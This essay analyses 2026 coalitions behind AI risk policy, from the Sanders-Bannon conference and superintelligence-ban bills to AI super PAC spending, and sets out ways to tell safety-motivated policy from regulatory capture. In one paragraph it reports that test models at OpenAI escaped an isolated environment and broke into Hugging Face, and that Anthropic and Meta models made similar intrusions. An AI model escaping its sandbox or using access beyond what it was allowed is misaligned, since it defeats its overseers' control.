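# Political coalitions around AI risk policy, and how to tell safety-motivated policy from opportunistic policy

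## Background: what is being judged

AI risk policy covers the laws, treaties and company commitments that people justify by the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its backers now include scientists, AI companies, trade unions, churches, populists of left and right, and governments, and they want different things from it. On 15 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon, a nationalist strategist who had worked in Donald Trump's first White House, spoke one directly after the other at a conference in Washington. Both called for curbs on AI and attacked the "oligarchs" who run the industry. Sanders urged a treaty with China to pause advanced development, while Bannon urged the US government to cut China's AI sector off entirely, according to The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*. Curi (2026),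 in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, reported that speakers across the event mostly agreed that safeguards should be stronger, but not necessarily on what they should be.

Someone could believe everything both men said about the danger and still not know which remedy to support or why each man wanted his. Sanders had campaigned against the very rich for decades before he took up AI, and Bannon had long wanted a break with China. Sincere people often see a new danger through the politics they already have, so an opportunist would sound much like them.

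### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a week after the conference addresses both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would ban, among other things, any system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity or its disempowerment, in which people could survive but no longer be in control. Much of the public anger about AI concerns other matters. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), and a voter could support such a measure because they want cheaper electricity, without having any view on extinction.

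*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and their makers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are *frontier developers*. Because the most capable models keep changing, a legislator who wants to regulate them has to pick fixed tests. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act uses two: more than $100 million in computing to train the system and, where an operator offers it to others, at least $500 million earned from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

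*Safety rhetoric* is public argument that justifies a policy by citing the danger of a technology, whether or not the speaker believes it. Sanders's comparison of superintelligence (AI more capable than any human) to nuclear weapons is safety rhetoric, and calling it that is not a judgment of his honesty.

A *safety-motivated policy* is one its backers would still want if it brought them no other gain. An *opportunistic policy* is one its backers justify on safety grounds but want mainly for money, votes or power. In a clear example from the 1880s, American dairy interests, which sold butter, warned that margarine spread disease and persuaded Congress to tax it.

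A *pretext* is a stated reason for an official act that is not the real reason. A mayor uses a pretext if he closes an opposition newspaper because of its unsafe fire exits but ignores worse exits next door. *Authoritarian politics* is politics that frees rulers from the checks of courts, legislatures, the press and elections, or that punishes dissent. Indira Gandhi's government practised it in India between 1975 and 1977, when it jailed opponents, censored newspapers and postponed elections.

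People who downplay a danger can be opportunists too. An investor who calls the warnings absurd because a slowdown would cost him money deserves the same questions as a company that stands to gain from a licence requirement.

### How AI risk entered politics

Before 2023, the idea that AI might end humanity was mostly confined to a small circle of researchers and philosophers. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that later organised the Washington conference, published a letter asking for a six-month halt to AI training. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley ignored it. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of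 modern AI research, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Many of the people warning about AI were therefore also building it, which has complicated arguments over motive ever since. In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

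Signatories gave up very little by signing those statements. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed legal duties. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow safety plans and keep a means of shutting the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

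Governments' attitudes toward AI shifted at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Vice President J. D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement, but the United States did not (Associated Press, 2025).

Opposition to the industry meanwhile broadened. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and wide scientific agreement that it could be safe. Hinton and Bengio signed again, this time alongside Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, according to CNA's *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban*. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*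 also named Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates and an adviser to the Pope as signatories. Transformer disclosed that its publisher takes money from the institute. A poll released with the statement found that 30% of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and that another 34% would allow it only once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The White House was moving in the opposite direction. A week before the statement, its AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering".

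In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models; Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). In September leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, and Trump replied that AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" (WKAR, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, 2026). By the end of the month he and six technology executives had signed an accord on AI oversight, which WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* described as voluntary and largely about audits.

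### Danger, merit and motive

People in these disputes often talk past one another because some are arguing about whether the danger is real, others about whether a given policy reduces it, and others about why its backers want it. Trump's "hoax" is a claim about the danger. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was talking about policy when he said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. WKAR reported that he also said he supports guardrails. Sacks's charge of fear-mongering is about motive. Vance's argument in Paris that restrictions would "unfairly benefit incumbents" is about who gains, and it could be correct even if the danger is real.

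Bannon is better than most at separating whether AI executives can be trusted from whether AI is dangerous. He told the Washington audience that nobody can trust what an oligarch says, referring to executives who were by then warning about their own products. He still regards the danger as serious.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) offers some evidence about what divides people on whether the danger is real. It used a set of language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared opposing arguments premise by premise. On existential risk, it covered 209 conclusions, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and the rest neutral. Optimists and pessimists disagreed about forecasts and about what would cause what, but rarely about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks overstated,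 and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, and Koçak and colleagues studied what the speakers said in public and made no claim about why they said it. Still, if the crux is whether failures are recoverable, evidence about failures can help resolve it in a way that a list of who profits cannot. Motive matters only when judging testimony. When a company is the only source for a claim of danger that would help it sell something or hurt a rival, the claim deserves less weight. This is a reason to be less sure that the danger exists, but not a reason to think it doesn't.

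The first and second questions can have different answers for a single bill. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill applies to systems that a company offers to third parties, and to incidents outside structured testing. The breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so the bill as described may well not cover the event that prompted it. A legislator who fully accepts the danger and trusts both sponsors could still want the text changed.

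AI laws are too new for anyone to say which of them worked, so the table below uses older and smaller dangers to show how the motives behind a policy and its merits combine.

| | The policy reduced the harm | The policy failed or did damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Backers mainly sincere** | Taking lead out of American petrol, from the 1970s | Stripping intact asbestos out of American schools, in the 1980s |
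| **Backers mainly opportunistic** | Taxing white phosphorus matches out of existence, 1912 | Taxing margarine as a health menace, 1886 |

The geochemist Clair Patterson, whose measurements did much to start the case against leaded petrol, lost oil industry research funding because of that work. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than three quarters between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The parents who wanted asbestos removed from classrooms were just as sincere. But asbestos in good condition sheds few fibres, and removing it carelessly fills the air with them. The Environmental Protection Agency eventually advised schools to leave undamaged asbestos in place.

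White phosphorus rotted the jaws of match factory workers, and labour reformers wanted it eliminated. So did the Diamond Match Company, the largest American maker, which owned the national rights to a safer compound that its rivals would then need. Objections to Diamond's potential profit helped delay a bill to tax white phosphorus matches until the company gave up the patent in 1911. The tax passed the next year, and the disease vanished from American match factories. The tax would have protected workers just as well if Diamond had kept the patent and profited from it. The margarine tax, by contrast, protected nobody's health and raised the price of a cheap fat for people who could not afford butter.

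All four coalitions had mixed motives, which is why the table says "mainly". Reformers and a would-be monopolist both backed the match tax, and removal contractors profited from parents' fear. But every cell in the table has an example, so knowing a backer's motive cannot settle whether a policy is good. At most, it can help a reader decide how suspiciously to read the policy's text.

### Why motive still matters

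The match tax was two cents per hundred matches, which a clerk could apply without using judgement, and the private hopes of Diamond's directors had no further effect once Congress had voted. The AI bills now before Congress would leave decisions to officials' judgement. Under the FRONTIER Act, as Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier developer's work on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted by Crowell & Moring. Under Lieu's bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, and a company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

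*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that go further. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. The Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a company's work, while most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

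An official with that much discretion can block a critic's model and approve a donor's, or can do nothing while something dangerous goes ahead. Motive is the best available guide to which of these will happen, and it matters more when a law grants more discretion.

A bill's sponsor may be sincere when the officials who would use its powers are not, so the officials' motives may be the ones to look at. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If they passed one of these bills in 2027, cabinet members serving a president who has called the danger a hoax would issue the orders until January 2029.

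### The order of the steps

Whether the danger is real depends on the evidence about forecasts and mechanisms, but people who disagree about it can still examine a policy in the same way. The first step is to list the backers, since nobody can check for a gain without knowing who would receive it. The second is to look for commercial gain, including from regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own benefit. The third is to look for gain in state power, including from securitisation, in which leaders present an issue as a threat to survival so that the public accepts measures outside normal politics. The reader can then test the stated purpose by asking whether the backers behave as they would if the danger were their real reason. The policy's design needs a separate test, because the backers' motives don't settle whether a law is good. The last step is to decide whether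 to join the coalition, on what terms, and when to leave it.

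## Listing who backs a policy and what each gains

People often support the same law for different reasons. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), by the economist Bruce Yandle, offers a theory of how such coalitions form and why they tend to win. Yandle was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed regulations for another federal body, hoping to teach officials enough economics to stop them wasting money. Many of them already knew the economics. More surprisingly, companies did not always oppose the costly rules, and some feared he would succeed in getting rid of them.

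### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle concluded that companies and workers often want a rule because it protects them from competitors, new technology or losses. His example was the laws that shut bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because their legal competitors had to close that day.

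The Baptists supply legitimacy, because a legislator can repeat their moral arguments to voters but cannot say that he is closing the bars to help criminals. The bootleggers supply money by putting some of the profit they expect from the law into politics. Yandle revisited the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) and argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough on their own.

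Yandle also noticed that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than about its principle. A Baptist might want to ban drinking on Sundays as well as selling alcohol, but a bootlegger would oppose that because he needs people to keep drinking. His best real example is the Clean Air Act of 1977. Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, expensive equipment that removes sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. Mining interests in the eastern states, whose coal was high in sulphur, also celebrated, because power companies that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

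Nobody in such a coalition has to lie, because the Baptists mean what they say and the bootleggers can keep quiet. The two groups don't have to meet either, since each can lobby the same legislator separately. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that applies the theory to AI, accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that companies may share their worries, but argues that the rules will still tend to burden small firms more than large ones.

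However, almost any law benefits someone, which limits what the theory can prove. Yandle wrote of bootleggers and Baptists, "They are everywhere." A rule that hospitals must sterilise their instruments benefits companies that make sterilisers, but people don't conclude that infection is a pretext. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of opportunistic policies and 95% of sincere ones have a backer who profits. A reader who thought the two equally likely, and then found a profiting backer, should raise the probability of opportunism from 50% to only about 51%. Stronger evidence would be a fact that is much less common among sincere policies, such as the profiting company having drafted a clause that did nothing about the danger.

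People can also benefit from the absence of a law. Susan Dudley, an economist who worked on regulation under several administrations, applied the theory to deregulation in *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) and found that the pattern is universal. An investor who wants to avoid the cost of AI rules can rely on the arguments of people who sincerely believe in small government, much as the bootlegger relied on the Baptist's.

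Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* points out that the 1983 account also leaves out voters. In the NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI would harm society more than help it, NDTV Profit reported. A politician who needs those voters can want AI restrictions even if no company pays him to support them.

### The coalition for restrictions

The broadest alliance of 2026 formed around *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles that the Future of Life Institute released in March. The institute had brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to New Orleans that January. According to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relayed reporting by The Verge, the guests did not know who else was coming, and the organisers deliberately left out AI companies. By late November,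 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. The signatories include Bengio, Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and industry figures such as Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later led AI work at Microsoft.

The text has 34 principles. One repeats the institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Others would require tests of whether chatbots worsen suicidal thoughts, deny AI systems legal personhood, or send executives to prison over products that cause catastrophic harm. One explicitly opposes regulatory capture. A signatory may care deeply about one principle and merely tolerate the rest, so a signature alone is weak evidence of what that person wants.

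Trade unions were more specific. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, attached its own statement, which endorsed the "spirit" of the principles and listed eight policies, including wider collective bargaining, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research and development. The statement does not mention extinction or superintelligence. It fits Yandle's remark that labour wants protection from technological change, but a union that openly seeks to protect jobs is not using a pretext. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) reports that Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, wanted politicians to say that safety matters as much as innovation. She offered as a model an agreement with Microsoft that keeps students' data out of AI training.

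Weingarten, Catholic Archbishop Salvatore Cordileone of San Francisco, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals all spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, the Washington conference where Sanders and Bannon appeared. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reported that religious organisations, including the Congress of Christian Leaders, had also signed the declaration. The declaration lists faith communities among the relationships that AI should not supplant, which gives churches a reason to sign unrelated to superintelligence.

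In May 2026 Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, sent Trump an open letter with more than 60 signatures. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) described the signatories as loyal allies of the president. They asked for mandatory testing and "government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI systems" before release, and compared the systems to nuclear materials and aircraft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reported that around three dozen signatories were church leaders. Clergy therefore made up more than half of the signatories, though the letter made news as a revolt in Trump's movement.

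The letter and the declaration have overlapping backers, and Bannon signed both. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the letter's signatories, and Joe Allen, a co-founder of Humans First, had attended the New Orleans meeting. The overlap isn't improper, but anyone who counts the two documents as separate evidence of alarm is partly counting the same people twice.

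### Sanders and Bannon

Sanders and Bannon disagree about whether Congress or the president should act. Sanders wants Congress to pass a bill he introduced with Casar, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what Sanders's announcement called the "corporate death penalty", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Bannon told the Assembly that the remedy "has to be executive action", Scripps News reported. He wanted his audience to press Trump to act alone.

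On China, Sanders cited the arms agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev as a model for a treaty. Bannon would cut off China's access to advanced chips, bar Chinese nationals from American AI labs and keep Chinese entities out of American capital markets, according to The Straits Times. The plans overlap on export controls. Sanders's bill would make it American policy to use tools such as these to stop superintelligence abroad, and Bannon's chip ban is one. An official could therefore carry out much of Bannon's plan while citing Sanders's reasons.

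### Companies and the White House

AI companies take different positions on regulation. Anthropic supports stricter regulation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million to Public First, a network of political groups that favours it. OpenAI's position is less clear. According to the Los Angeles Times, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the technology leaders whose calls for more government oversight put them at odds with Trump. But its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network that wants light regulation. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave that network $25 million. Leading the Future wants a single national rulebook that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

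Axios found that most White House officials believed America would win the AI race by keeping regulation light and striking down most state AI laws. Even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval. The order Trump signed in June gave the government a way to review advanced models but let companies refuse, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. In September he told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence," as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

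The last column of the table lists what each actor would plausibly gain, inferred from their position. A sincere backer would have an entry there too.

| Actor | Stated reason | Remedy sought | Gain if it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Companies are racing to replace people with systems nobody can control | No superintelligence until it has scientific consensus and public support | Influence, donations, a lasting role in policy |
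| Sanders | Superintelligence threatens humanity as nuclear weapons do | Statutory ban, pause, new federal department, treaty with China | Public power over billionaires he has long opposed; a campaign issue for the left |
| Bannon | Executives hide the danger and answer to nobody | Executive action; quarantine of China's AI sector | The break with China he already wanted; ground won from Trump's technology donors |
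| Humans First | Frontier models threaten security, children and workers | Mandatory tests and government approval before release | A say in Republican AI policy |
| Trade unions | Work is essential to human dignity | Bargaining rights, limits on AI at work, copyright protection | Jobs, wages and members |
| Churches | AI could displace family and faith | Human control, child protection, testing | Moral authority; less competition from artificial counsellors |
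| Anthropic | Powerful models need stronger safeguards | Stricter regulation | Rules that also bind rivals and may weigh more on small ones; a reputation for caution |
| OpenAI | Altman cites the need for oversight; Brockman's network cites the benefits of AI | More government oversight (Altman); light national rules (Brockman) | Under either remedy, rules that a large company can afford |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Americans should get the benefits of AI | Light national rules that override state laws | Lower costs for the companies it invests in |
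| White House | America must win the AI race | Light regulation, voluntary review, few state laws | Growth to take credit for; support from technology donors |

A list of what each backer gains is incomplete without their losses, because some stand to lose more than they gain. For example, OpenAI researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz endorsed the pause in Sanders's bill, even though it would stop the most advanced work at both companies.

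Sanders also has wider economic aims. He has proposed a $7 trillion AI sovereign wealth fund to give the public a share of the industry's wealth, as his office announced in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. He put the fund in a separate bill, and his summary of the superintelligence ban does not include it. This is modest evidence that he isn't using fear of extinction to get an economic programme through Congress.

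### The money in the 2026 midterms

Both company-funded networks work mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, and Public First launched months later to counter it.

The largest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so defeating Bores did not gain Leading the Future an ally.

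The victory also cost the network future donations. After OpenAI employees revolted over the race, Brockman withdrew a second planned donation of $25 million, about three times what the network had spent against Bores. Ron Conway, the only Democratic funder the super PAC had named, later said he would not give again.

By its own count, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won (59%), NDTV Profit reported. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won (85%), with two races still uncalled. Judged by win rate alone, Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, did much better.

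A political fund can raise its win rate by giving to candidates who will win anyway. If a fund backs 40 candidates who win safe seats and eight who lose close races, it can truthfully announce that 83% of its candidates won, although its money may not have changed any result. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, Stan reported, citing WIRED. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.1 million or $4.8 million, depending on the count, for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost, although the state is strongly Republican.

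Analyses of competitive races also need care. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side favoured by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. Most of this was cryptocurrency money, including more than $64 million on the Ohio Senate race, while the AI spending in White's list of losses adds up to only about $7 million. Her count also groups rival AI networks together. It treats Public First's $960,000 effort in an Alabama primary as an industry loss and the Colorado victory of Manny Rutinel, whom Public First supported, as an industry win, though she notes that the other AI super PACs probably wouldn't celebrate it.

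The mixture of crypto and AI money also explains why White's and Sledge's findings seem to conflict. White found that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, looked only at AI groups, using federal records from before election day, and found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million into the fight over Bores.

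Counting safe seats in November can understate Public First's record, because in a seat that one party always wins, the primary decides who holds it. Public First backed Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who narrowly won her primary, but such a count would wrongly treat her victory as certain from the start. Measuring the effect of either network's spending would require estimating how each race would have gone without the money, and none of these tallies includes such an estimate.

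Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee their support on policy. Representative Ben McAdams of Utah was among Leading the Future's top beneficiaries and called for "federal guardrails". The network also spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and then came out for state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

### What critics say about each network

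Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors corporate influence, counts Leading the Future among what his organisation calls "corporate supremacist" super PACs. Sledge describes the method, pioneered by the crypto industry, as building a huge fund and using it to punish candidates who want rules the donors oppose and reward useful candidates in both parties. Public Citizen has taken a side in the dispute by signing the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but the campaign against Bores fits the description. Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesman, replied after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and that anyone serious about passing it should build a broad coalition. He is right about the 60 votes, but that threshold also favours his side, because a network that wants little regulation can succeed by blocking bills, while Public First has to get them passed.

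Public First's critics say that it serves Anthropic. At the Assembly, Bannon extended the charge to the whole industry, saying that companies calling for safety rules were "creating a moat, a cartel". R Street's version is milder and more plausible because it requires only that fear of AI make costly rules popular and that large companies can bear them more easily. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson described the election as a defeat for the industry's campaign against regulation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network speaks for the industry, but it doesn't rule out that one company could gain at the expense of the others.

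Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of the money goes to elections. But if Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's other work, the nonprofit can spend more of its unrestricted donations on elections.

### The clause each backer would keep

Because bootleggers care about details, it is useful to ask which clause each backer on the list would fight hardest to keep. Eastern mining interests would have fought for the scrubber requirement. If Congress had instead set a limit on sulphur and let power companies meet it with cleaner coal, environmentalists would still have had cleaner air, but the miners would have gained nothing.

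A reader can often find the clause a backer cares about most by looking at which amendments it refuses, what it trades away and where it spends money. The two AI networks spent heavily for or against people who had written state laws. Public First supported Bores in New York, Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, and Leading the Future spent millions against Bores. This suggests that both care a great deal about whether a federal law would override state ones. If Congress offered Leading the Future a choice between a strict national rulebook that overrode state laws and a light one that left them alone, its choice would show whether it objects to conflicting rules or wants fewer rules.

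Bannon rejected the idea of a treaty that would pause advanced AI in both the United States and China, and continued to support the quarantine. If he fears the technology wherever people build it, a pause that inspectors could verify in China ought to appeal to him more than a quarantine that leaves Beijing free to continue. He could reasonably object that China would cheat. A reader can test that objection by asking whether he would accept a treaty with inspections strict enough to catch cheating.

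Sanders's motives may be easiest to judge from how his bill defines superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might include AI already on sale. If opponents offered to pass the ban with a definition limited to systems that could disempower humanity, a sponsor who mainly feared extinction would have good reason to accept, while one who mainly wanted to curb AI companies would hold out for the broad wording.

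A backer who refuses to give up a clause he profits from may still be acting in good faith. He may be defending it because it does the most to reduce the danger, as the Diamond Match Company could have done with the match tax. The reader therefore has to ask how the clause would affect the stated danger if a different company, party or country stood to gain from it.

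## Checking for commercial advantage

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets regulation to serve its own interest instead of the public's. Critics accuse AI companies of it both when the companies ask for rules and when they oppose them, but few critics say what would prove the accusation.

### What it takes to show capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He listed four things an industry can want from government: money, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices. He thought most industries would prefer limits on new competitors to money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that then take a share of it.

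Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every American state put on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Concern for the roads cannot explain that difference, since a truck does the same damage however many stations it serves. Comparing states, Stigler found that limits were tighter where railways made shorter hauls and trucks threatened them more. But he also found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators cared about the roads.

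Stigler's paper became the founding text on regulatory capture, although he never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. He later advised scholars to infer a law's purpose from who benefited. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this method finds capture nearly everywhere, because almost any rule benefits somebody. They ask anyone alleging capture to offer a defeasible model of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

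A model is defeasible if evidence or argument could show it to be wrong. One example is "Licensing AI developers serves the public if it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying products", which an accuser could support with incident records and estimates of the harm from delays. "Whatever the licensing agency decides is in the public interest" is not defeasible, because no evidence or argument could count against it.

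To show a shift, the accuser needs two things to compare, such as drafts of a bill from before and after a company's lobbyists saw it, or the duties in a statute and the duties an agency enforces.

Action and intent are the hardest to show, because the proof is usually in private memos, proposed amendments and meeting notes. Even a damning letter may prove little. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, predicting that the commission it created would come to take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one man with a stake in the matter expected.

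They admit that their standard will miss some real cases. The closest American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not admitted a new major airline since 1938, and even there they find it hard to prove what the airlines did. Someone deciding whether to support an AI bill this year will not have the companies' memos, so it is reasonable to distrust a clause on less evidence than it would take to call the law captured.

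Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. When it is weak, industry influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than without it. When it is strong, the public would be better off scrapping or replacing the rule. Capture can also loosen regulation. They call this corrosive capture and think most of the recent alarm has been about it.

### The arithmetic of a moat

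People who say that AI safety rules protect large companies from small ones often call the rules a moat. The rules would do this by imposing a fixed cost. In an invented example, a law costs every developer $2 million a year in lawyers, tests and reports. That is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and 20% for one with $10 million. If the small firm had been making a 10% profit, it now loses $1 million a year instead of earning $1 million. The cost barely affects the large firm, which may gain overall if the small one closes.

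A useful rule can also favor large firms. Conversable Economist (2022), an economics blog, cites two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: American requirements to prove that new drugs are safe, and the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010. Large firms can bear the costs of both far more easily than small firms can.

A revenue threshold removes most of the problem. If the law applies only to developers earning more than $500 million, the firm earning $10 million pays nothing. The hardest-hit firm is then one just above the threshold, which pays 0.4% of its revenue. That is still 40 times the share the largest firm pays, but it is unlikely to put anyone out of business. But a threshold also exempts a small firm with a dangerous product, because revenue is a poor guide to what a laboratory could build. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of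 dollars while it had nothing to sell.

### Mattel and the toy law

In 2008 Congress passed a safety law without such a threshold and later had to amend it. The summer before, Mattel, the largest American toymaker, had recalled toys that its Chinese contractors had coated with lead paint, including nearly a million Fisher-Price toys in the United States. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which one House member voted against. The act set strict limits on lead and required testing by outside laboratories for products made for children aged 12 and under.

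Laboratories charge by the design, no matter how many copies the maker sells. Suppose, again with invented figures, that testing a design costs $1,000. A company that sells 500,000 copies pays a fifth of a cent per toy, while a woodworker who sells 200 pays $5. Small makers formed the Handmade Toy Alliance and warned that the law would put them out of business. Many of them worked in wood or cloth and had nothing to do with the recalls.

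Mattel, whose recalls had prompted the act, avoided part of the testing requirement. The act let a manufacturer use its own laboratory if the regulator was satisfied that company managers could not influence the results, and in 2009 the regulator approved several of Mattel's. Mattel could therefore test its own toys, while its smallest competitors had to pay outside laboratories.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence is suggestive but incomplete. If the public interest was to keep lead away from children at a reasonable cost, making a woodworker pay to test unpainted maple departed from it. Mattel also benefited, but that doesn't show that it sought to burden small makers. Legislators alarmed by the recalls and in a hurry could have written the same text without any help. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that hasty technology laws invite capture because officials who don't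 understand an industry have to ask its dominant companies for advice.

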